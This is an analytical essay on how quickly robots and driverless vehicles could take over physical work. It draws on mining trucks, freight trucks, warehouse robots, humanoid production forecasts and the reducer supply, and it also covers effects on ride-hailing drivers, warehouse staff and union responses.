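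In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra debate whether driverless cars predict how quickly other robots will improve. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, says that covering driverless cars and delivery robots taught him that physical technology always takes longer than people expect. Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, thinks driverless cars mainly lacked good enough software and that humanoid robots do too, so the robots could improve quickly as AI does.

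### Similar machines in different places

One way to find out what slowed the automation of driving is to compare machines that all carry loads but work in different surroundings.

| Machine | Driverless use began | Recent scale | Surroundings | Worst likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port container carriers | 1993, in Rotterdam | Many large ports | Fenced yard | Damaged cargo, or an injured worker |
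| Warehouse carriers | Mid-2000s | Most of Amazon's million robots | Floor laid out for robots | Damaged goods |
| Mining haul trucks | 2008 | 5,684 in July 2026 | Closed site, trained staff | Death of a worker |
| Delivery drones | 2016, with medical supplies in Rwanda | Small zones in a few US cities | Mostly empty air | Falling on someone |
| Pavement delivery robots | Late 2010s | Campuses and small city zones | Public pavements at walking speed | Blocking the way |
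| Driverless taxis | 2020 | About 4,000 Waymo cars | City streets | Death |
| Oilfield sand trucks | December 2024 | 37 at one company in September 2026 | Remote industrial roads | Death |
| Freeway freight trucks | May 2025 | 25 at one company in July 2026 | Public freeways | Several deaths |

The machines that started before 2010 all work on sites where the operator controls who enters and where everything goes. That control explains the order in which machines arrived better than the severity of a crash does. A mining truck with a 290-tonne load could easily kill someone, yet driverless ones were on sale 12 years before Waymo's service opened to the public. Pavement robots that carry lunch at four miles an hour are nearly harmless, but they came later than the trucks. A closed site makes a crash less likely, because few people are around and a truck that can't handle a situation can usually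 just stop.

Kodiak AI, an American truck company, provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Its technology was ready for slow industrial roads at least two years before it was ready for freeways. The company set out to automate long-distance freight, but its first driverless trucks carried sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin, in the south-western United States. By the third quarter of 2025, it had ten trucks working there with nobody in the cab. By the end of June 2026, it had 35, and the trucks had passed 40,000 paid hours, according to Kodiak AI (2026). By the end of September, 37 trucks had done about 58,000 hours, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). At the start of December, two years after the first sand deliveries, the company was still preparing its first driverless freeway service, for IKEA.

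The sites differ in their supply of drivers as well as their roads. Kodiak's chief executive told Trucking Dive that remote industrial sites have even more trouble finding drivers than long-distance freight companies do, so automation saves them more. Scarce labour probably helps explain why remote mines and oilfields bought the trucks early. It explains less about warehouses, many of which are near large cities, and it can't explain why Kodiak's freeway service is late, since freight companies are short of drivers too.

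Kodiak's hours also indicate roughly how much labour its trucks save. The fleet added at most 18,000 hours in the third quarter of 2026, or about 38 hours a week for each truck. If the trucks work at human speed, each one does the work of about one full-time driver, although in principle a machine could work several shifts.

### Freeways were harder than they looked

Around 2021, many experts expected driverless freight to arrive before driverless taxis. The transport engineer Steven Shladover gave the reasons in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*. Freeways have simpler traffic than city centres, and a truck with nobody in it can drive very cautiously without annoying a passenger. He thought small delivery vehicles had similar advantages. He expected limited freeway freight, small-package delivery and perhaps some driverless taxis during the 2020s.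 All three have happened, but freight came after taxis and is still far smaller.

Aurora, the leading American company in driverless freight, began commercial service in Texas in May 2025. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that its trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, on ten routes. Waymo's taxis cover that distance in less than a day. Aurora is growing quickly from a low base. In late 2025, Trucking Dive reported that it had five trucks and just over 100,000 driverless miles. It had 25 trucks in July 2026 and planned to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). In the second quarter it took in $2 million and lost $270 million.

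Paxton, a roboticist, argues that the simplicity of freeways misled people. People find freeways easy because little happens on them, but developers of self-driving vehicles have to worry about rare catastrophes, which are much worse at high speed. A fully loaded American truck weighs about 36 tonnes. At 65 mph it has about 85 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne taxi at 30 mph, and it takes longer to stop than a car.

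Most physical jobs also include small duties beyond the main task. If a truck breaks down, for example, the law requires someone to put out flares or similar warnings, and a driverless truck has nobody to do it. Aurora has had to develop warning lights as a substitute, and Paxton calls this a major issue in its expansion.

### Mines after a slow start

Of the factors considered here, controlled surroundings best explain early adoption, but they don't guarantee rapid growth. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu began selling driverless mining trucks in 2008. Fifteen years later, the world's surface mines had fewer than 1,600 driverless trucks, 975 of them in Australia, according to GlobalData figures cited by S&P Global (2023).

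The trucks worked. Caterpillar, Komatsu's American rival, had moved five billion tonnes with its system in under ten years, according to its *Milestone* (2022). Komatsu's customers have now moved 11.5 billion tonnes, according to *Komatsu becomes first OEM to commission 1,000 ultra-class autonomous haul trucks*. That is about 40 million loads of 290 tonnes. Even a proven truck can spread slowly, because mines keep their machines for many years and a new system has to fit in with the loaders, crushers and people already there.

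Then the number of autonomous mining trucks in China rose sharply. The trade publication Mining Technology gives GlobalData's counts for 2024 and 2025, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) has the latest counts.

| Autonomous haul trucks at surface mines | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
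| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

The number in China grew almost sevenfold in two years, while the number elsewhere grew by about a fifth. Mining Technology's 2025 article forecast a world total of close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, and the total passed that level more than four years early. The 2026 count includes trucks that have the equipment but do not yet drive themselves, so the amount of driverless work may have grown less than the count.

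The jump probably came from new suppliers rather than the degree of constraint, since Chinese mines were already closed sites in 2015. By 2026, the Chinese manufacturers Tonly and LGMG had more autonomous trucks in the world's mines than either Komatsu or Caterpillar. The jump is the best evidence here for the optimists, because it shows that a machine can stay in a small niche for 15 years and then spread several times faster than before. Even so, Mining Technology puts the autonomous share of mine trucks, surface drills and underground loaders at just 4.2%. In Australia, well over a tenth of haul trucks are autonomous or equipped to be.

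Robots that work can still spread slowly if they don't earn much, as pavement delivery robots have. Lee visited the delivery company Starship at George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that its robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but most places still didn't have its robots. He suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin margins slowed the company down. A pavement robot saves a few dollars per delivery, while a mining truck that runs around the clock can replace several well-paid drivers.

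### Why other work could move faster

Today's developers start with much better learned models than Google had in 2009. Robots can already make beds in unfamiliar houses, and general AI models are starting to help control them. The AI company Anthropic had its models supervise a robot policy by judging each movement the policy proposed. On tasks the policy could already do, earlier models ruined most of its performance. The best current models reduce it only a little, but the policy still does better without them. On tasks the policy can't do alone, the best models already improve the results, so progress in chatbots could reach robots this way.

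In many tasks, a robot can also work slowly and try again. This may be their largest advantage over driving, because even a mediocre robot can start work and learn from its mistakes. Waymo, by contrast, had to make its cars extremely reliable before it could remove the first safety driver.

Driverless freight trucks arrived later than driverless taxis. Carrying no passengers helped them less than people expected, because the main danger is to other people on the road.

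Robots on private sites need fewer permits than driverless vehicles on public roads. A warehouse has to follow workplace safety rules but doesn't need a state permit for each new kind of robot. California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) covers the dispute. However, permits explain only part of driving's delays. Aurora could already run trucks without drivers in Texas, but after several months it still had just five there.

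### Why other work could move slower

Driverless car developers started with a machine that manufacturers had spent a century making cheap and durable, and that mechanics everywhere could repair. Nobody has comparable experience with robot hands. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Such a robot would be useless to most employers, however good its software. Batteries also limit how long robots can work. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, and wheeled ones for 10 to 20 hours.

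Cotra replies that today's robot bodies could do a lot if they had better control. Remote operation tests this well because a person supplies the intelligence and the robot only the body. People operating Physical Intelligence's large industrial arms got most of the way through folding a shirt at their first attempt. But a test of a few minutes doesn't measure wear, and Aurora's experience supports Lee on this point. Within weeks of the launch, Paccar, the established manufacturer that supplied Aurora's trucks, asked for observers to return to the cabs because the trucks contained prototype parts.

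Roads also have shared rules. Lanes, signs and traffic lights look much the same across a country, and nearly everybody on the road knows what they mean. No such rules determine where people keep their saucepans or how a previous electrician ran the cables.

Driving is also a single task with a huge market, so investors could justify spending billions of dollars on it for years before it earned anything. Few would spend that much on a robot that only changes hotel beds. Robot foundation models could spread the cost of development over thousands of tasks, but this would solve the problem only if adapting a model to each task is cheap. Training data for these tasks are also harder to collect than driving data were.

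Lee expects most employers to choose specialised machines and pay a person to do the last few percent of the job. Someone might, for instance, carry parts to a robot bolted to the floor or unload a driverless truck. The claim about hours could still be true, since a machine that does 95% of the work has taken over most of the hours. But somebody has to be on the spot for the remaining 5%, which is cheap to arrange in a building full of workers and expensive at the top of a telephone pole.

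### Four jobs compared with driving

| | Warehouse picking | Hotel cleaning | Electrical repair | Care of frail people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the surroundings | The employer | The hotel, apart from guests' belongings | Nobody; every building differs | The person's household or a care home |
| Can the robot try again? | Usually | Usually | Only if it notices the fault | Often not while lifting someone |
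| Worst likely failure | Broken goods | Broken belongings | Electrocution, or a fire months later | Injury or death |
| How similar the work is from day to day | Very, on one site | Fairly, within a hotel chain | Not very | Similar routine, but each person differs |
| A person nearby to finish the job | Yes | Yes | Usually not | In a care home, but often not in a private home |

Warehouse picking offers robots nearly all the advantages of a mine, and mistakes do less harm, so the long delay in driverless cars is a poor guide to how soon robots will do it. Amazon's stowing robots already work at nearly human speed, although they drop items far more often than a driverless taxi could safely make mistakes. Mining is a better comparison, and its record suggests that most warehouses could still be without robots years after the robots are good enough.

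Hotel cleaning looks promising because a chain may have thousands of nearly identical rooms, which are usually empty when the cleaner arrives. Figure's robots made the bed in 67% of attempts in homes they had never seen, and a hotel could train them on its own rooms. However, the test didn't include stripping the bed, putting on clean sheets or scrubbing a shower. A cleaner who has half an hour for a room can't wait long for a slow robot, but several robots could work on different floors while one person follows them and corrects the beds. Safe driving in San Francisco is little evidence that robots can do this work, because the main obstacle is handling objects.

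Electrical repair combines the worst difficulties of driving and handling objects. A loose connection may look fine when the robot leaves and start a fire months later, so the robot can't rely on noticing its mistakes and trying again. It also has to work in spaces it can barely see into. Rivière and Denain cite a robot that inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, at 27 seconds each, but they found none that had even attempted to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer, where space is tight. Wiring behind a wall is even harder to work on. And if a robot completes nine-tenths of a repair, an electrician still has to travel to the house to finish it, which may take as long as doing the whole job would have. Driving's 17 years are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate how long this work will take to automate.

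Caring for frail people resembles driving in some important ways. People move unpredictably and react to the machine, mistakes can kill, and stopping halfway through a lift may be as dangerous as carrying on. Robots will therefore probably take a long time to start lifting, washing and dressing people. Even Waymo's safety record is only mildly encouraging, because taxis keep people safe by avoiding contact with them, and these tasks require contact. Transporting people in wheelchairs is easier. At Narita Airport, near Tokyo, self-driving wheelchairs take passengers between floors, though perhaps only along fixed routes.

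Care workers spend much of their day on laundry, tidying and meals, and hotel cleaning is a better comparison for that work than driving. A robot could take over many of these chores without lifting anyone, but the person it helps might still need someone to come every morning. In a care home, an aide freed from chores could spend the whole shift lifting, washing and dressing more residents. An aide who travels between private homes would save less time, because the journeys would take as long as before.

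## How fast robots could be built and replace workers

Even if a robot could do most physical jobs, very large numbers would have to be built before robots did half the work. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were produced worldwide in 2025 and that existing parts suppliers could support roughly 500,000 a year. If robots become good enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027, they consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

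### The part that would run out first

Most of a humanoid's parts are plentiful. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, or torque, while a knee has to move slowly and carry a heavy body. A reducer reduces the speed and increases the torque. If its ratio is 100 to 1, a motor spinning at 3,000 turns a minute moves the joint at 30, with nearly 100 times the torque.

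| Type of reducer | Typical joints | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | About 12 | 1 million |

These limits assume humanoid makers get every reducer in the world. Industrial arms need them too, so the real limit is lower. It would be lower still if robots had complicated hands. Tesla's current humanoid, Optimus, has about 50 motor units in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that if the whole industry copied that design, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers.

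Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. They must be precise to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but making them doesn't require clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with suppliers' current plans. They think it could grow 10 to 30 times after a surge in demand. This 10 to 30 times range is a judgement about what almost unlimited money could achieve, and the estimate of 5 to 10 million robots depends heavily on it.

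### Factories and wartime production

A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China when rushed, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of floor space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. The car industry is far larger than that, so building and converting factories would delay the start of a boom more than it would limit its size.

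A plant that the Chinese company UBTECH opened in Liuzhou in September 2026 suggests that the floor-space estimate is about right. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) gives its area as 14,000 square metres and its planned output as more than 10,000 robots a year. That is about 0.07 robots per square foot a year, close to the 0.09 that Denain and Rivière assumed. UBTECH aims to finish a robot every ten minutes, so 10,000 would take about 1,700 hours. The plant could make several times as many by running day and night, if it had enough parts and buyers. But when the plant opened, UBTECH had tested the ten-minute pace only in simulation and in a very short run.

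For the speed of growth, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand, most of them in wartime.

| Product | Yearly growth before the surge | Yearly growth after it |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times |
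| Small attack drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7 times |

In the cases they consider most comparable, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They assume that by the end of 2027 the world will be making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that output every nine months, which multiplies it by 2.5 each year. A surge would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5, and after three years output would reach 9 to 34 million a year. They round this to 10 to 30 million, then settle on lower numbers because building new factories and reducers would take up much of the first year.

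The comparison could be wrong in either direction. Wartime governments could order car makers to stop making cars, and engineers already knew how to build most of the planes and tanks. Nobody yet has a settled design for a humanoid robot's hand. But a machine that could replace most manual workers would attract far more money than artillery shells did.

### A billion robots a year

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reaches a number about a hundred times higher. He starts from the weight of the cars that factories make each year, which is about 90 million cars at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so if converted car plants could produce half that total weight in robots, they would make roughly a billion a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take under five years.

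He also explains that so many people would want a humanoid because it would cost so little. In industries such as solar power, costs have fallen by around 20% each time production doubled. At that rate, making a thousand times as many humanoids would cut their price from $100,000 to about $10,000. A $10,000 robot that runs continuously for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour, or less than a dollar including electricity and maintenance.

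The weak point is the conversion by weight, because a press that stamps car doors can't cut a wrist gear. A billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times what the world makes now. To get there in five years, output would have to multiply by 4.6 every year. American synthetic rubber production grew about that fast during the Second World War, but for a shorter time and from a much less developed industry. Car makers do cut gears in huge numbers, so some of their equipment and skill would carry over.

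A reader who replied to Todd made a similar objection. Big car factories depend on several layers of suppliers, and a shortage from any one can stop the line. Robots also need finer parts than cars do and must be calibrated one by one. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. That seems too pessimistic now that UBTECH has an assembly line, but the point about suppliers is sound. Todd acknowledges that without the car factories, growth from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

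### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion. If robots could do the work in robot factories, and in the mines and power stations that supply them, they could make more robots without waiting for human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, describes three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers by watching through cameras and giving advice, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then take over the labour and build more robots. Much later, microscopic machines multiply within days or weeks.

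The note estimates that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One method compares what US factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. The ratio is about one half, so factories that made only more factories would need about two years to double. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The other method is to work out how soon a robot could earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months, but building more robots would also require new factories, which brings the doubling time to around a year.

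Binder (2026) did a more detailed version of this calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. He used official US tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaced their workers with robots and computer chips. This economy would also double about once a year. But it would start with hardly any robots and too few of the machines that make machines, so electricity output would take about four years to double. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years.

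| | What has to happen first | Who builds the robots | What limits production | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | Demand surges at the end of 2027 | People, in new and converted factories | Reducers and building time | 5–10 million a year plausible after three years |
| Todd | Robots can do many human jobs | Converted car plants, perhaps with help from AI | Weight of material the plants can process | A billion a year within five years |
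| Forethought and Binder | AI can do nearly all human work | Robots directed by AI | How fast machines can reproduce themselves | Output doubles about yearly |

Binder and the Epoch AI researchers therefore largely agree about the first several years. Both arrive at tens of millions of robots by the end of that period, and they differ mainly on what happens later. Todd's figure is the outlier because it leaves out the years needed to build the machines that make the parts.

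Binder's economy also requires AI that can do the work of a mine electrician or a machine fitter, and he writes that current systems are "not close" to such general ability. He argues that even if robots couldn't do everything and people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. The arithmetic is right, but those people would have to move to wherever the remaining tasks were and learn to do them. He also expects that a boom might at first draw more people into factories. Demand for physical workers could therefore rise during the years when robot production was growing fastest.

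### Shipments in 2026

The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the total to more than 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) and the robotics news site HumanoidMegaHub. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, more than three times the roughly 16,000 shipped in 2025.

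Other firms count differently:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese companies alone |

ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the lowest and highest figures, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's. The firms also disagreed about 2025, for which Omdia expected only about 13,000 humanoids, according to TechNode (2026). One likely reason for the disagreement is that some robots with a human-like upper body run on wheels, and not everyone calls them humanoids. All the counts show very fast growth, but a growth rate is reliable only if it compares figures from the same firm.

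Counterpoint's third-quarter figure was about 45% above the average for the previous two quarters. That implies a doubling time of around eight months, slightly slower than the six months Denain and Rivière found for 2022 to 2025. They had warned that the earlier pace wouldn't last, because it is much easier to double a few hundred robots than a few hundred thousand. If that earlier pace continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids. According to GDN Online (2026), Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of half a million in 2030, no more than today's supply of reducers could support.

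Few of these robots do physical work that people were paid to do. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of first-half shipments were for entertainment, research or collecting training data, and 19% were for service roles such as guiding visitors. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

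### Tesla's production line

Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, provides a test of how quickly a car plant can switch to making robots. Tesla stopped building the Model S and Model X there in May 2026 and began installing a line for its Optimus robot in their place. By October it had started what it calls early production. This quick start supports the estimate that a conversion takes six to ten months.

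High-volume production is taking longer. The Information reported that Tesla went from a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the spring to several hundred in August, and wanted more than 1,000 by the end of the year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). Tesla designed the line for a million a year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors that reaching that rate would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla's October update gave no production target (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*). By early December, Musk expected large-scale production around the last quarter of 2027.

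One line making a million robots a year would need twice as many reducers as the world's makers could supply now, even if Optimus had simple hands. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that an Optimus engineer said in October that the hand and the custom gears were among the parts still causing trouble. Musk said the robot must not wear out after a month, and its fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant use. He expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

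Tesla keeps most of its robots for testing and gathering data. Those that work in its factories do specific tasks in supervised areas. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks, because it has no customers using them and collecting data, as it does with its cars. So it is building thousands of robots before it has one that can do general work. This will save time if the software improves quickly, but if the hands need another redesign, many of the robots will be out of date before anyone uses them for work.

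### From robots to workers

A robot that works at one third of human speed for 20 hours a day does about 47 human-hours of work in a seven-day week, which is more than a full-time job. If it is out of order a tenth of the time, that falls to 42 hours, and a technician might spend two hours a week on it. Supervising it takes another 14 hours of human work a week if one person watches ten robots, or 3.5 hours if one person watches 40, which is close to Waymo's ratio for remote assistance.

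The robot then saves 26 hours of human work a week with close supervision, or 0.65 of a full-time worker, and about 36 hours with light supervision, or 0.9 of a worker. At full human speed with light supervision, it would replace three workers.

The size of the fleet at the end of 2031 depends on how production grows. The table assumes that production grows steadily from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to the rate in the first column at the end of 2030, then doubles during 2031. It also assumes that no robots wear out.

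| Yearly production at the end of 2030 | Humanoids by the end of 2031 | Workers replaced at one third of human speed, close supervision | At one third of human speed, light supervision | At human speed, light supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 7 million | 5 million | 7 million | 22 million |
| 10 million | 22 million | 14 million | 20 million | 66 million |
| 15 million | 32 million | 21 million | 29 million | 96 million |

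Half of the world's physical work takes at least 400 million people. Even the most favourable cell in the table is less than a quarter of that. When a boom starts matters as much as how strong it is. If demand surged at the end of 2028 instead of 2027, the fleet in the middle row would be about 7.5 million instead of 22 million.

The United States could automate a larger share of its physical work than the world as a whole. On the broad count, half of that work is done by 34 million people, and about 11 million robots could do it at human speed. In the middle row, that would be half of all the humanoids in the world. Chinese companies now make about 95% of humanoids, so American employers would have to outbid Chinese employers for Chinese robots or build a large industry of their own.

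Actual savings can be much lower than these. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics centre in October 2026 with more than 90 robots that are three to four times as productive as people. Its headcount fell by 39, or about 0.4 of a worker per robot. A fast robot replaces few people if it often has to wait for work or does only one step of a longer process.

### Cheaper, specialised machines

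The claim also covers robots that don't look like people, such as industrial arms. By Epoch AI's count, factories bought about 570,000 industrial arms in 2025, and annual purchases double only every eight years. At this pace, factories would buy about four million arms from 2027 to 2031, many of them to replace old ones. Denain and Rivière think production of established machines could double every 10 to 16 months after a surge in demand. If that growth started at the end of 2027, manufacturers would make between 9 and 22 million new arms by the end of 2031.

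Amazon's stowing robot gives an idea of how much labor each new arm might save. If a person needs one minute to deal with each dropped or damaged item, the robot saves 27 minutes of human work for every hour it runs. If it is scheduled to run 20 hours a day and loses a tenth of that time to breakdowns, it would save 57 hours a week, or the work of 1.4 people. At that rate, the new arms would replace 13 to 31 million workers.

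Small wheeled machines are much easier to make. The world produced about 33 million in 2025, mostly robot vacuum cleaners, though these mainly do housework that nobody was paid for. If employers bought 100 million wheeled machines and each machine saved an hour of paid cleaning or carrying a day, they would replace about 17 million workers. The amount of cleaning and carrying to be done would limit the use of such machines long before factory capacity did.

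Adding the optimistic figures of 66 million for humanoids, 31 million for arms and 17 million for wheeled machines gives about 114 million workers. This total is generous, because humanoids and arms would compete for the same reducers. It excludes driverless vehicles, which can use the car industry's existing parts. But *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency count of only about 8,000 commercial driverless taxis worldwide in 2025. Production would have to follow a path much closer to Todd's than to Denain and Rivière's to reach 400 million workers by the end of 2031.

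### Drivers in cities with driverless taxis

Ride-hailing drivers are the first large group of workers to compete with robots in public. Gridwise, an American company whose app tracks drivers' earnings, compared the whole country with five areas that have driverless taxis (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco). Drivers in those five areas completed 5.3% fewer trips an hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Quartz. Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported that trips per hour fell nearly twice as fast there as nationwide, and that hourly pay fell in three of the five areas while rising nationally.

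The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* gives earlier figures by city:

| | Change in drivers' hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% |
| United States | +1.0% |

Pay fell most in San Francisco, which has the most Waymo cars, as one would expect if the cars were responsible. Austin fits less well, because pay fell further there than in Phoenix, even though Waymo had opened to the public in Austin only in March 2025, with a small fleet, and had offered driverless rides in Phoenix for years. More drivers or weaker demand could explain part of the change in any of these cities. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of driverless taxis from other causes.

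The same page shows that ride-hailing companies have given up some income in these cities. Over two years, their platform fee rate fell by 17.6%, while it rose by 6.9% nationwide. Bonuses per trip rose by 186%, compared with 41% nationwide. Perhaps companies such as Uber and Lyft are paying to keep drivers and riders from leaving. If so, hourly pay understates the pressure from driverless taxis, and drivers could lose more if the companies stopped paying.

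Driverless rides don't replace human-driven ones one for one. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed the receipts of 268 regular Uber customers who had started using Waymo. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, their Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate as those of 9,493 customers in the same areas who never used Waymo, and their total rides rose. So some of their Waymo rides must have been trips they would otherwise have made by another means or not at all. But the sample is small and consists of unusually heavy users, who might have taken more Uber rides if Waymo hadn't existed.

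Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to Landymore (2026), in *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*. There can't be enough of these jobs for everyone, because supporting driverless cars takes only a fraction of the work that driving did.

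### Warehouses and factories

Amazon mostly expects to reduce its workforce by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing them. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's automation team expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. The team expected that number to exceed 600,000 by 2033, when the company expected to sell about twice as many products. The team aimed to automate 75% of operations. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and didn't represent its overall hiring plans.

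The newspaper reported that Amazon needed about a quarter fewer people at its most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, than it would have without the robots. Yet Amazon's American workforce had more than tripled since 2018, to nearly 1.2 million, while it installed hundreds of thousands of robots. Aeon also added more than 11,000 workers across the company in the year its new centre shed 39. A growing company can automate a large share of its tasks and still employ more people, so its headcount is a poor measure of how much work machines have taken over.

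Studies of industrial robots cover a longer period. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some areas were more exposed to robots because they had more of the industries, such as car making, that were adopting them everywhere. The economists estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is about three jobs lost per robot and about 400,000 in total, a small part of the American workforce.

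Results differed in other countries. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) found that robots raised productivity in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 without significantly affecting total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of hours worked fell. In Germany, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Many workers stayed with their employer and changed tasks, while fewer young people entered manufacturing.

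Results also depend on whether economists look at single companies or whole industries. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots went on to employ more people, while those that didn't lost jobs. In France, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) found that competitors lost more jobs than adopters gained. An employer can therefore truthfully report that robots created jobs on its site while total employment in the industry falls.

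These studies are good evidence that machines which spread over decades didn't cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about a fast transition to more general robots. Scripted robot arms took over a narrow set of tasks, mainly in car and electronics plants, and displaced workers could look for jobs in shops, kitchens, warehouses and care homes. Robots that could do those jobs too would leave workers fewer other jobs to move into, and a change within five years would give them little time to retrain.

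### Unions and city governments

Workers have already organised against driverless taxis in several cities. Ride-hailing drivers in Atlanta rallied in July 2026 and circulated a petition calling for regulation of Waymo (95.5 WSB, *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta*, 2026). In August, a union representing them said the cars were pushing down their pay (Landymore, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, 2026).

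Their power depends largely on who makes the rules. In California, the state rather than its cities regulates driverless taxis, and in August 2023 its Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides around the clock in San Francisco over the city's objections. The Teamsters union, which is now suing over the state's truck rules, twice persuaded the legislature to pass bills requiring a person in every heavy driverless truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

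Opponents have had more success elsewhere. Boston city councillors proposed in 2025 that every driverless car carry a human safety operator, which would remove most of the saving from not needing a driver. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature. American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their contract keeps fully automated terminals out of those ports until September 2030, which covers most of the period to the end of 2031.

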